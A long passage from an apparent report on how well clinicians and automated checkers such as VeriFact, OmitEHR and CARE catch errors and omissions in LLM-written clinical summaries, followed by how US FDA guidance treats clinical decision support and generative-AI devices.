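A study at a Seoul hospital, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, October 2025), found signs of this. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases and, after an hour's break, edited AI drafts for the same cases. The drafts came from a version of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, which the team had trained further on medical text and the hospital's own notes. Three other emergency physicians rated all the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each had been written.

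| Average score | Written by hand | AI draft, unedited | AI draft, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The edited notes scored higher than the handwritten ones on every measure. Compared with the unedited drafts, they were more concise but slightly less complete and correct. For patients who had needed a specialist's opinion, the raters found the unedited draft more useful than either the edited or the handwritten note.

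The differences between these scores are tiny, so they are weak evidence for dropping clinician review. Each rater saw the same draft six times, once alongside each physician's notes. When Song and colleagues counted only the first rating of each case, editing no longer made a significant difference to completeness or correctness. The raters also agreed poorly about correctness, with a consistency score of 0.39, where 1 would be perfect.

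Average scores are also a poor way to detect rare, serious errors. One of the 50 drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Even if that mistake had lowered the draft's correctness score from 5 to 1, the average across all 50 would have fallen by only 0.08. Five of the six physicians removed the false statement, and the least experienced one left it in.

The study shows less about whether physicians catch omissions. Six of the 50 drafts left something out, and the same item was missing from 21 of the 36 notes (58%) that physicians had written by hand for those six cases. Song and colleagues infer that the missing items weren't very important. That may be right, but it could also mean that physicians and the model overlook the same things, which would make it hard for a physician to notice the omission. The team did not report how often physicians restored the missing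 items when they edited the drafts.

The physicians also kept most of the AI draft. On a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1, their edited notes scored 0.83 against the AI draft and 0.69 against the notes they had written themselves for the same patients. One physician's edited notes were slightly closer to that physician's own version. The median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32 seconds, possibly in part because the physicians had already seen the cases.

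A smaller trial at Kyoto University Hospital had the opposite result. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, randomly assigned physicians in the eye department to edit AI drafts or write from scratch. Seventeen of them completed the documents for six invented patients. The drafts came from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model the developers chose for its speed. Specialists rated each document out of 10.

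| Average quality score | Written from scratch | AI draft, unedited | AI draft, edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Referral letter | 6.8 | 5.3 | 8.0 |

Editing raised the drafts' scores by 1.8 and 2.7 points. The evidence is limited because a single specialist rated all the documents for each case, and in the main analysis the edited summaries' lead over those written from scratch was not statistically significant. But the gap between edited and unedited drafts was much larger than any difference in the Seoul study.

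The quality of the drafts probably explains much of the contrast. In Seoul the drafts were better than the physicians' own notes, so editing had little to improve, while in Kyoto they were worse. The Kyoto physicians also spent roughly six and a half minutes editing each summary, compared with about half a minute per note in Seoul, though the documents were different. If draft quality does explain the contrast, a hospital that measures the benefit of editing with one model can't assume the same benefit with a better one.

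### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can also plant errors in drafts, so they know exactly how many there are to find. In a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 messages from simulated patients with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one physician fixed all four. Even so, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

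The medical news service Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors. Fifteen out of 20 is 75%, the figure Healthcare Innovation gave, so both are probably describing the same simulation and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

Other experiments test how physicians respond to bad diagnostic advice from an AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* examined whether physicians with AI training would still be vulnerable to it when they could choose whether to use the model. In the design described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI each worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. The model's suggestions contained deliberate, clinically significant errors for one randomly chosen group and no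 errors for the other.

Physicians in the group with flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Only about 70% of all the physicians consulted the model, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the difference between the groups. The study scored the quality of reasoning, so its results cannot show what share of the flawed suggestions physicians caught.

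Research on an older type of AI provides more exact numbers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They also saw ratings they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

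| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. Junior doctors also did worse in other studies. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates on Clinical Decision-Making in Breast Imaging*, the more senior trainees had about a tenth of the junior trainees' odds of automation bias, though the study included only 20 residents. These results should worry hospitals that assign discharge summaries to their most junior staff.

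Physicians sometimes do much better at catching errors. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical LLM from Google. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses. The trial's investigators conclude that cardiologists identified most of the hallucinations and made fewer errors overall when working with AMIE. But if the hallucination count came from the cardiologists' own reports, it would leave out any they missed, and the true catch rate would be lower.

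The results that can be expressed as catch rates vary widely.

| What clinicians checked | Errors | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge drafts for children | Unsupported additions | 82% (18 of 22) |
| Discharge drafts for children | Wrong expansions of abbreviations | 27% (6 of 22) |
| Emergency notes in Seoul | One false procedure, seen by six physicians | 83% (5 of 6) |
| Replies to patients' messages | Planted errors in four drafts | 33% on average |

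The two high catch rates are for false statements that had no basis in the notes. Based on the low rates, clinicians appear much more likely to miss a false statement when it fits the rest of the text. A single catch rate for "clinician review" would therefore depend heavily on which errors a tool tends to make.

ChatEHR's summaries average 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies each. If clinicians caught 82% of the hallucinations but only 27% of the inaccuracies, about 1.3 of the 2.33 errors would remain, and nine in ten of those would be inaccuracies. At these rates, a new version with no hallucinations would remove only about a tenth of the errors clinicians miss. The real catch rates could be quite different, since a mixed-up number may be easier or harder to spot than a wrong expansion.

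### How often clinicians check at all

People in an experiment may check more carefully than usual because they know someone is watching. For *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 126 physicians, residents, nurses and public health specialists at a large Romanian hospital between January and March 2026, asking what they do in ordinary work. Of these, 56 used generative AI for documentation at least once a week, mostly the public version of ChatGPT and mostly for referral letters and discharge summaries.

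These regular users said they checked an average of 70.3% of outputs line by line before putting them in the record. Even if they caught every error in those outputs, they could still miss errors in the other 30%. The real share may be lower, because people tend to overstate how conscientious they are.

Nearly two-thirds of the users (64.3%) had found at least one error that could have affected a patient's care if it had gone into the record. This figure is not an error rate, because it depends on how many documents each person had produced and how closely they had read them.

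Users who trusted the tools more checked a smaller share of their output, though the correlation was modest (−0.31). Stoiacovici and colleagues could not determine which came first. Trust may lead people to check less, but people who check less will also find fewer errors and have fewer reasons to lose trust. If both happen, a clinician could become steadily more confident in a tool that hasn't improved. Worrying about errors doesn't seem to be enough to prevent this, because 73.2% of the regular users said they were concerned about factual mistakes, nearly the same share as among everyone else.

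The survey covers one hospital, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The tools it covers were consumer chatbots with no direct connection to the hospital's records. Users of a tool built into the EHR might check less, because the hospital has approved it, or more, because the source notes are one click away.

### How closely these tasks resemble chart summaries

None of these experiments tested a clinician reading a summary of a long chart before meeting the patient. The emergency discharge drafts are similar in form, since an LLM condensed notes into a shorter document. But the clinician signing a discharge document has usually just treated the patient and can recognise a false statement from memory. A physician in Seoul who remembered the case from an hour earlier had a similar advantage. An anaesthetist who hasn't met the patient can't check the summary this way, so the 82%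 catch rate for unsupported additions is probably too high for pre-visit summaries.

Replies to patients are shorter than chart summaries, but they pose a similar problem because the draft looks finished and the physician may have to look something up to find an error. The planted errors were frequent, at four in 18 drafts, and clinicians who met a serious error in only one summary in 100 might be even less prepared. But physicians have more reason to be careful with real patients than with invented ones.

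Diagnostic advice is the least similar to chart review, because a physician who doubts a suggested diagnosis has to weigh it against her own reasoning and can't look up the answer. The diagnostic experiments are therefore better evidence that physicians defer to AI than of how many wrong doses they would overlook.

The closest match is the NYU Langone study, in which some hallucinations remained after the residents' three-minute edits. The study did not report what share of the hallucinations the residents caught. There is even less evidence about omissions. Some of the faulty replies to patients contained harmful omissions, but PcMed Project gives no separate catch rate for these omissions.

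### Tested changes to the review process

Hospitals could try to help clinicians catch more errors by changing how they review drafts, for example by adding links to sources, as Stanford did with MedAgentBrief. According to Epocrates, the hospital emailed the drafts overnight to the attending physicians, who could use, edit or ignore them. Every draft in the pilot had links, so with no comparison group, it's unclear from the pilot whether links helped anyone find an error.

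*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, offers some indirect support for links. It reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Links make a stated fact easier to verify, so they should reduce this deference. They would help less with ambiguous abbreviations and would not help with omissions.

Explaining an AI's recommendations has a less promising record. The same review reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong advice more. This research concerns recommendations, but chart tools could have a similar problem. Readers may trust a sentence more because it has a citation, even if they never open the citation.

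Highlighting would direct the clinician to the sentences most likely to be wrong, but only if software can identify them. None of the experiments described here compared review with and without highlighting.

The evidence on training is better, but discouraging. The physicians in the GPT-4o trial had completed 20 hours of instruction, probably far more than a video like Stanford's would provide, and flawed suggestions still lowered their scores. Because both groups had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the physicians would have done even worse without it. Stoiacovici and colleagues call verification a trainable behaviour, but their survey did not test any training.

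The effect of simply requiring a check has been easier to measure. In Kyoto, editing raised the average quality of drafts by 1.8 to 2.7 points out of 10. In Seoul, editing lowered completeness by 0.11 points out of 5 but removed a false procedure five times out of six. Neither team tested a more specific requirement, such as making the clinician confirm each drug dose or open the allergy list before signing.

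A hospital could test one of these changes by giving two groups of clinicians the same summaries with planted errors, providing links or a required checklist to only one group, and comparing how many errors each group caught. With about 70 planted errors per group, the hospital would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 27% to 50% of errors caught. It would need more planted errors if each clinician reviewed several summaries, because a clinician who misses one error is more likely to miss the next.

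## Whether software can do part of the checking

Software usually looks for doubtful statements by having an LLM check each claim in the summary against the record. This works fairly well for statements in the summary, but finding what the summary left out requires a different kind of tool.

### Checking one claim at a time

The best-known version of the method comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, who graded chatbots' biographies of people against Wikipedia. They split each biography into atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information. Whole sentences were too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The score is the share of facts that the source supports:

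score = supported facts / all facts

The knee-replacement patient's summary contains about eight facts. Her record supports five of them: her age, her sex, the atrial fibrillation, the apixaban and the planned operation. It doesn't support the dose, the March echocardiogram or the normal result, so the summary scores 5/8, or 63%. Adding either her cefazolin reaction or her postcode would raise the score to 6/9, or 67%, because every supported fact counts equally.

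Min and colleagues assume that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia meet these conditions reasonably well, but charts often don't. Their score also doesn't count missing facts, so a model can raise it by writing less.

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to patient records. The software splits both the summary and the patient's notes into short statements. For each statement in the summary, it retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant statements from the notes, with their dates and note types. An LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) then marks the summary's statement as supported, not supported or not addressed. One summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason for a patient's intubation, but the retrieved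 notes showed that doctors had intubated the patient for a procedure, so the judge marked the statement as not supported.

For the knee-replacement patient, the software should retrieve the 5 mg entry from her medication list and mark the 2.5 mg dose as "not supported". It should mark the echocardiogram as "not addressed", because her record contains no heart scans. This could save an anaesthetist a long search.

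The splitting step can introduce errors of its own. One summary reported that several tests, including a heart ultrasound, showed no sign of various conditions. The software turned this into a claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eye, which that test cannot detect.

### How well judges agree with clinicians

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. Some were written by physicians and others by Llama 3.1 70B, the model also used to judge the statements. Three clinicians labelled each statement, which took 1,618 hours in total, or about two and a half minutes per label. At that pace, one clinician would need almost two and a half hours to check a summary with 60 facts.

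For the AI-written summaries, VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' majority verdict on 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of single facts. Individual clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of facts. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, but the comparison favours the software because a majority vote cancels out individual mistakes. A single clinician would probably also agree with the majority more often than with another individual.

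Overall agreement can also hide poor performance on errors. If 95% of the statements in a set of summaries were true, a judge that approved everything would be right 95% of the time and catch no errors. The clinicians' own agreement fell to about a third, little better than chance, on statements that at least one of them had marked as not supported. Some fall was inevitable, because this group excludes every statement that all three accepted. But with agreement this low, researchers have no firm set of known errors to test a judge against.

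VeriFact was also poor at distinguishing statements that the record contradicts from those it never mentions. Shah and colleagues adapted VeriFact to estimate ChatEHR's error rates, so their total error rate may be more reliable than their breakdown of errors into hallucinations and inaccuracies.

Agreement was lower for summaries written by physicians, at about 79% even when Chung and colleagues combined the two negative verdicts. The physicians had included things they knew from other sources, which the software couldn't confirm. A hospital should run this kind of check before a clinician edits the draft, because afterwards the software would flag much of the true information the clinician had added.

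Other LLM judges grade a summary as a whole. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a study by Croxford and colleagues in which OpenAI's o3-mini scored record summaries on nine qualities, such as accuracy and organisation. Its scores agreed strongly with clinicians' scores (0.818, where 1 is perfect agreement). It took 22 seconds per summary, while a physician took about ten minutes. Such scores could help a hospital compare two tools, but an anaesthetist couldn't use them to find which dose in a summary is wrong.

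### Finding what the summary left out

To check for omissions, someone, or some model, first has to decide which facts in the record belong in the summary.

One answer is to ask clinicians which facts matter. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, senior physicians named three key facts for each of 30 patients, and a jury of ten LLMs voted on whether each summary included them. For summaries by a tool based on GPT-4o, the jury's agreement with a panel of seven physicians, corrected for chance, was 81%. A single physician's agreement with the other six was 67%, which is a fairer comparison than VeriFact's. With a single prompt, GPT-4o included only 48% of the key facts.

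This method can't detect the omission of a fact that nobody listed. The physicians took their key facts from the original discharge summary, so a fact missing from that document was unlikely to be on their list. An anaesthetist who has never opened the knee-replacement patient's chart couldn't list the cefazolin letter as a key fact.

*OmitEHR*, developed at Stanford, learns what matters from summaries that clinicians wrote before LLMs were widely used. Its dataset covers 5,000 internal medicine admissions at one academic hospital, with 2.9 million sentences of notes. GPT-5-mini labelled each sentence by whether the clinician's hospital-course summary stated it, reflected it indirectly or left it out. A smaller model then learned to predict which sentences a clinician would have used.

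For a new patient, OmitEHR ranks every sentence in the notes and keeps the top 100. An LLM checks whether the AI summary covers each of them, and the software flags the uncovered ones as possible omissions. This takes under 20 seconds and costs $0.03 to $0.13 per summary. LLM costs don't rise with the length of the record because the LLM never checks more than 100 sentences.

Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also reviewed ten candidates per summary from a rival method in which GPT-5-mini judged the importance of every sentence. They didn't know which method had produced each candidate.

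| Candidates (250 per method) | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini judges importance |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 (56%) | 83 (33%) |
| Confirmed by both | 71 (28%) | 17 (7%) |
| Summaries with an omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

OmitEHR clearly did better, but the confirmation rates may be too high for both methods. Each candidate came with an AI-written explanation of its context, and the clinicians saw no decoys, so nobody knows how often they would have confirmed an unimportant sentence.

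The review also didn't measure how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per admission. An indirect measure suggests that it misses many. On average, the top 100 sentences contained only 52% of the sentences that GPT-5-mini had labelled as stated or reflected in the clinician's summary. Some of the remaining sentences would have repeated the same information, and the labels are uncertain because they agreed only moderately with clinicians' labels.

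OmitEHR would not have found the cefazolin letter, because it uses only notes from the current hospital stay. It learns from what clinicians tend to write and leave out, so even with older documents added, it might rank a drug reaction low if clinicians usually record reactions in the allergy list instead of the hospital course.

### How CARE chooses what to flag

A judge produces a score, and someone has to decide how low a score must be before the software flags a sentence. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) sets this threshold with conformal risk control, a statistical method that keeps the average rate of missed errors below a chosen target. CARE flags doubtful sentences in the summary and also shows clinicians which source sentences the summary has probably left out.

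CARE first needs a set of calibration documents whose errors are already labelled. In the main tests, Llama 3.3 70B wrote the summaries, and GPT-5 labelled them by marking which summary sentences the source supported, which source sentences were important, and which of those the summary covered. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, then scored each summary sentence five times for support, and CARE averaged these into one score from 0 to 1. In use, CARE has only the cheaper model's scores and flags any summary sentence that scores at or below the threshold.

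A higher threshold flags more sentences and misses fewer errors. For each possible threshold, CARE counts the calibration documents that contain at least one unsupported sentence it would leave unflagged. (Bedi and colleagues call all such sentences hallucinations, even those that contradict the source.) The observed risk, *R*, is this count divided by the number of calibration documents, *n*. CARE then chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies

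(*n* × *R* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

where *α* is the target.

The extra 1 in the numerator and denominator represents the next patient's document. Nobody knows yet whether CARE will miss an error in it, so the rule counts it as a failure. If the next document comes from the same population as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1. Its chance of being a failure is therefore no more than the share of failures in the whole group.

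Suppose a hospital has 199 calibration documents and a target of 5%. The rule becomes (failures + 1) / 200 ≤ 0.05, so at most nine documents may contain an unflagged hallucination. The counts below are invented.

| Threshold | Documents with an unflagged error | Result of the rule | Meets the 5% target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 | 15/200 = 7.5% | No |
| 0.6 | 10 | 11/200 = 5.5% | No |
| 0.7 | 9 | 10/200 = 5.0% | Yes, with the fewest flags |
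| 0.8 | 4 | 5/200 = 2.5% | Yes, but with more flags than necessary |

The hospital would use a threshold of 0.7. With only 18 documents, it could not meet a 5% target at any threshold, because even with no failures the rule would give 1/19, or 5.3%.

CARE uses two thresholds for omissions, because it shows a source sentence only if it seems both important and poorly covered by the summary. CARE lists 441 pairs of thresholds, starting with those that show the most text, and tests them in order until one fails. From the pairs that passed, it uses the one that shows the least text. The hospital can then be 95% confident that CARE will hide no more than the target share of omissions, averaged across documents. Choosing the thresholds separately doesn't work. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated only the importance threshold and then added one for coverage, CARE hid 19% to 50% of omissions, against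 a target of 15%.

### How much clinicians would still have to read

Bedi and colleagues tested CARE on four kinds of clinical text and on research articles, with a target error rate of 15%. They repeated each test with 100 random splits of the documents, and the average error rate stayed below the target for every kind of text.

| Text summarised | Summaries with an unflagged error | Summary sentences flagged | Omissions not shown | Source sentences shown |
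|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with patients | 12.2% | 13.7% | 5.7% | 29.3% |
| Hospital notes (public data) | 12.5% | 13.5% | 10.4% | 62.0% |
| Chest X-ray findings | 5.7% | 24.4% | 2.0% | 26.4% |
| Hospital notes (private data) | 12.8% | 22.6% | 9.1% | 65.7% |

In a summary of one conversation, CARE flagged a manageable six of 33 sentences, including both unsupported ones. It also showed six of the conversation's 38 turns as possible omissions, including both true ones.

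Long records are much harder. In the private hospital notes, CARE showed an average of 236 of 359 source sentences. If a chart takes 15 minutes to read and its summary takes two, reading two-thirds of the chart as well would bring the total to about 12 minutes, saving the clinician about three minutes instead of 13. About a fifth of the sentences shown repeated earlier ones, so removing duplicates would help a little.

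Even after reading all of that, she might not have seen every omission. CARE limits the average share of omissions that it hides, so it can still hide some in a long record that contains many. In the private hospital notes, it hid at least one omission in 94% of documents. In her case, the cefazolin letter could be a hidden omission.

Newer summarisers did not reduce the number of flags. When Bedi and colleagues replaced Llama with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini, CARE had to flag 37% to 62% of summary sentences to stay within the target. The researchers think these models wrote more sentences that the judge rated as only partly supported.

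### Where the guarantee stops

The 15% target is an average over similar documents, so the risk could be much higher for patients with long or unusual records. For unsupported sentences, the target is also an average over possible sets of calibration documents, so a hospital that happened to draw easy documents could miss its target without knowing.

The guarantee also depends on future documents resembling the calibration set. When Bedi and colleagues set the threshold on shorter private records and applied it to longer ones, 17.5% of summaries contained an unflagged error. Many other changes did no harm, and the omission thresholds stayed within the target in 19 of 20 transfers between kinds of text. But a hospital can't know in advance which changes are harmless, so it would have to recalibrate whenever it changed the summariser, the judge or the kind of record.

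Errors in the calibration labels also affect the results. In the conversation summaries, GPT-5 identified only about 48% of the sentences that clinicians considered unsupported. Even so, CARE flagged 73 of the 83 sentences (88%) that clinicians had marked across 46 documents. Results for omissions were less consistent. CARE hid 6.7% of omissions from the conversation summaries by one clinician's labels and 21% by another's, well over the target.

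Clinicians could label the calibration documents themselves. At the pace of the VeriFact labelling, one clinician would need about 240 hours to label 199 summaries of 30 statements each, not counting time to check for omissions.

Label errors are most dangerous when the judge makes the same mistakes. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini may share weaknesses because they come from the same company. GPT-5-mini gave a perfect support score to 7 of 19 unsupported sentences that GPT-5 had missed. In a simulation of the worst case, where the labels missed the same errors as the judge, 27% of summaries of the private records contained an unflagged error.

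A judge can also make the same mistakes as the summariser. If both interpret "PE 2017" as a pulmonary embolism instead of a pleural effusion, the judge will mark the statement as supported. Clinicians missed most errors of this kind in the children's emergency department trial, so the judge and the clinician could easily miss the same error. Using a judge from another company may help, but not if both models receive the same incomplete record. Neither could have reported the pathology results that Saint-Luc's software failed to index.

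None of these tools can detect when the record itself is wrong. Chung and colleagues point out that an error can remain in an old note after clinicians have corrected it in a newer one, and VeriFact may still retrieve the old note as evidence.

### Training a model with a checker

Developers can also use a checker to make the summariser more accurate. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, had Llama 3.1 8B write discharge instructions from hospital-course summaries. A detector marked unsupported statements, and the model revised its draft until the detector found none or the model reached a revision limit. They then used pairs of drafts to train the model to favour the revised version, so that it would need no revisions in use.

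| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Unsupported claims found by clinicians |
|---|---|
| Original model | 29 |
| Revising its drafts without a detector | 31 |
| Revising its drafts with a detector | 22 |
| Trained to prefer revised drafts | 15 |
| Trained on clinicians' own text | 57 |

Training on clinicians' own text nearly doubled the errors. Clinicians often write things they know from elsewhere, so the model may have learned to add details that its source didn't contain. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own discharge summaries could have the same problem.

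The preference training roughly halved the total, but the number of statements that contradicted the source stayed at eight. The whole reduction was in statements that nothing in the source supported, which clinicians may already be better at catching.

Training a model against an error detector also makes that detector less useful as a later check. The model learns to avoid errors the detector can find, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones the detector misses. A hospital would need a different checker, or clinicians, to measure how many errors remain.

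### Directing review or replacing it

Bedi and colleagues ran a small experiment on whether flags help clinicians. Three clinicians, who all co-wrote the paper, completed 75 reviews, 37 with flags from an earlier version of CARE and 38 without. They read the source and the AI summary, highlighted important content missing from the summary, and edited it.

Without flags, the three clinicians found only 50% of the omissions that GPT-5 had labelled, even though they had the full source and spent 11 minutes on each review. Their individual rates were 20%, 63% and 70%. They may not have reported some of the omissions because they disagreed with GPT-5 about what was important.

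With flags, the share of omissions found rose to 79% with no extra time. However, this counts an omission as found if CARE displayed it, even if the clinician ignored it. The clinicians themselves highlighted 60%, compared with 50% without flags, and that increase could have been due to chance. By GPT-5's labels, only about 18% of the omission flags were correct, or four or five of the 25 in a typical review.

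The flags had no clear effect on the finished summaries. Editing reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points with or without flags. Clinicians corrected or removed 56% of unsupported sentences when they had flags and 47% when they didn't, but they changed flagged sentences no more often than unflagged ones. The study was too small to rule out a benefit, but it gives no good evidence that flags lead to safer summaries.

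To replace the clinician, the software would have to withhold any summary it flagged as unreliable and release the rest without clinician review. Bedi and colleagues tested two versions of this with the same 15% target. The versions withheld between 29% and 84% of the clinical summaries, including many that contained no unsupported sentences. Up to about 15% of all summaries would still have gone out with an unsupported sentence, and neither version checked for omissions.

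These tools are therefore better suited to directing a clinician's review than to replacing it. They can flag a doubtful dose or a scan that nobody recorded, and Stanford plans to add warnings to ChatEHR about uncertain answers. But if a hospital told clinicians to read only the flagged sentences, then at CARE's measured rates about one hospital-course summary in eight would contain an unsupported sentence that no clinician had checked.

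## Where assistance ends and diagnosis or treatment begins

A summary can match the chart in every detail and still be directive, meaning that it points the clinician towards a particular action, such as stopping a drug or ordering a scan. Whether US law treats a chart tool as a medical device depends partly on how directive its output is. If the tool is a device, the developer may need the FDA's permission to sell it. Otherwise, each hospital has to decide for itself whether the tool is safe.

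### The four conditions in US law

The legal definition of a medical device includes software that helps diagnose or treat disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of software from that definition. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists among the exclusions software for hospital administration, electronic patient records, and the storage or display of certain data.

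Another exclusion covers clinical decision support, which helps health professionals make decisions about patients. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions that a software function must meet to qualify:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns or signals from equipment that measures the body.
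2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

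A function that fails any one of these remains a device. The test applies to each function separately, so the FDA can regulate some of a product's functions and not others.

Most chart tools can easily meet the rule on images and signals because they work with text. Software may summarise a radiologist's report, for example, but not interpret the scan. Repeated measurements are harder to classify. The FDA treats a single potassium result as medical information and a near-continuous series of readings as a pattern. Software that interprets an inpatient's daily blood chemistry and suggests several possible fluids can stay outside device regulation, but software that looks for signs of deterioration in hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings from the EHR is a device. A chat tool with access to both kinds of data could do either job, depending on what the user asks.

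The FDA says "patient data reports and summaries" can satisfy the condition on recommendations, so an ordinary chart summary for a clinician is unlikely to be a device. The law limits this exclusion to tools for health professionals, so software that gives recommendations to patients can't use it.

### What independent review means

Suppose a tool suggests vancomycin or clindamycin for the knee-replacement patient and links to the 2019 letter about her reaction to cefazolin. The anaesthetist can open the letter, see why cefazolin is dangerous for the patient, and choose between the alternatives. If the tool gave only the drug names, the anaesthetist would have to search the chart for the reason or trust the software.

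Besides links to the chart, the FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, what information the software needs, how it works, and how well it performed in validation studies. It also recommends that the output show the relevant facts for each patient and anything missing. Developers can meet the condition in other ways, and the FDA warns them against overloading clinicians with information.

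In one of the FDA's examples, software reads a patient's record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the decision isn't urgent. The FDA still considers it a device because the clinician can't tell which information it used, whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or which factors led to the suggestions.

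LLMs make this condition harder to meet. A tool can show the passages it used, but its written explanation may not describe how the model chose between two drugs. The tool may also be unable to report what information it is missing, as with Saint-Luc's unindexed pathology results.

The condition concerns what software enables clinicians to do, so a tool could satisfy it even if most users never opened the sources. The FDA does consider automation bias, and argues that it increases in urgent situations because people have less time to think. But the physicians who missed two-thirds of the faulty AI-drafted replies to patients' messages weren't handling emergencies, so time pressure explains only part of the problem. A tool's legal status as non-device software is therefore poor evidence that clinicians will catch its errors.

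### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a minor correction on 29 January. The revision made it easier for software to offer a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, a tool generally had to give clinicians a list of options, even when only one was medically sensible. The law firm Covington says this earlier requirement is hard to reconcile with established clinical practice.

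The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This policy, called enforcement discretion, does not change the FDA's reading of the law, so such software still falls outside the exclusion. Because guidance isn't binding, the FDA could change its approach without new legislation.

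Covington points out that the FDA does not explain how a developer should decide whether only one option is appropriate. This is a serious gap for LLMs, which can write a confidently worded plan whether or not good alternatives exist. The knee-replacement patient has at least two possible substitutes for cefazolin, so a tool that named only vancomycin would not clearly qualify.

The FDA's change on time-critical decisions was mostly in its reasoning, and it still considers software for these decisions a device. In 2022, the FDA said that such software failed the condition on recommendations. It now says that the software fails the condition on independent review, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for the advice.

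Small differences in use or data can therefore change how the FDA treats a tool. The left-hand column below lists examples that qualify for enforcement discretion if they meet the other conditions.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends a pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
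| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the scan to produce the findings |
| Estimates the risk of death in the year after a lung transplant | Uses near real-time measurements to guide immediate care |

Covington notes that the FDA did not define "time-critical". A tool that suggests next steps could go unregulated in a pre-operative clinic but not in an emergency department, where physicians have some of the strongest reasons to want a quick summary. The guidance also doesn't discuss AI directly, so developers have to work out how its examples apply to a chat window.

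### The FDA's two axes for generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which it introduced on its web page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper describes a grid for grading the devices' risk. One axis is what the software does and how independently it acts, and the other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the four positions on the activity axis.

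| Position | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | Gives information without pressing for an action | A risk score for a future cardiovascular event |
| Informational, action-directing | Tells the user what to do | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care |
| Action-taking, supervised | Acts under a health professional's supervision | Starting a set of clinical orders that a physician oversees |
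| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Acts alone | Prescribing a drug without a physician's involvement |

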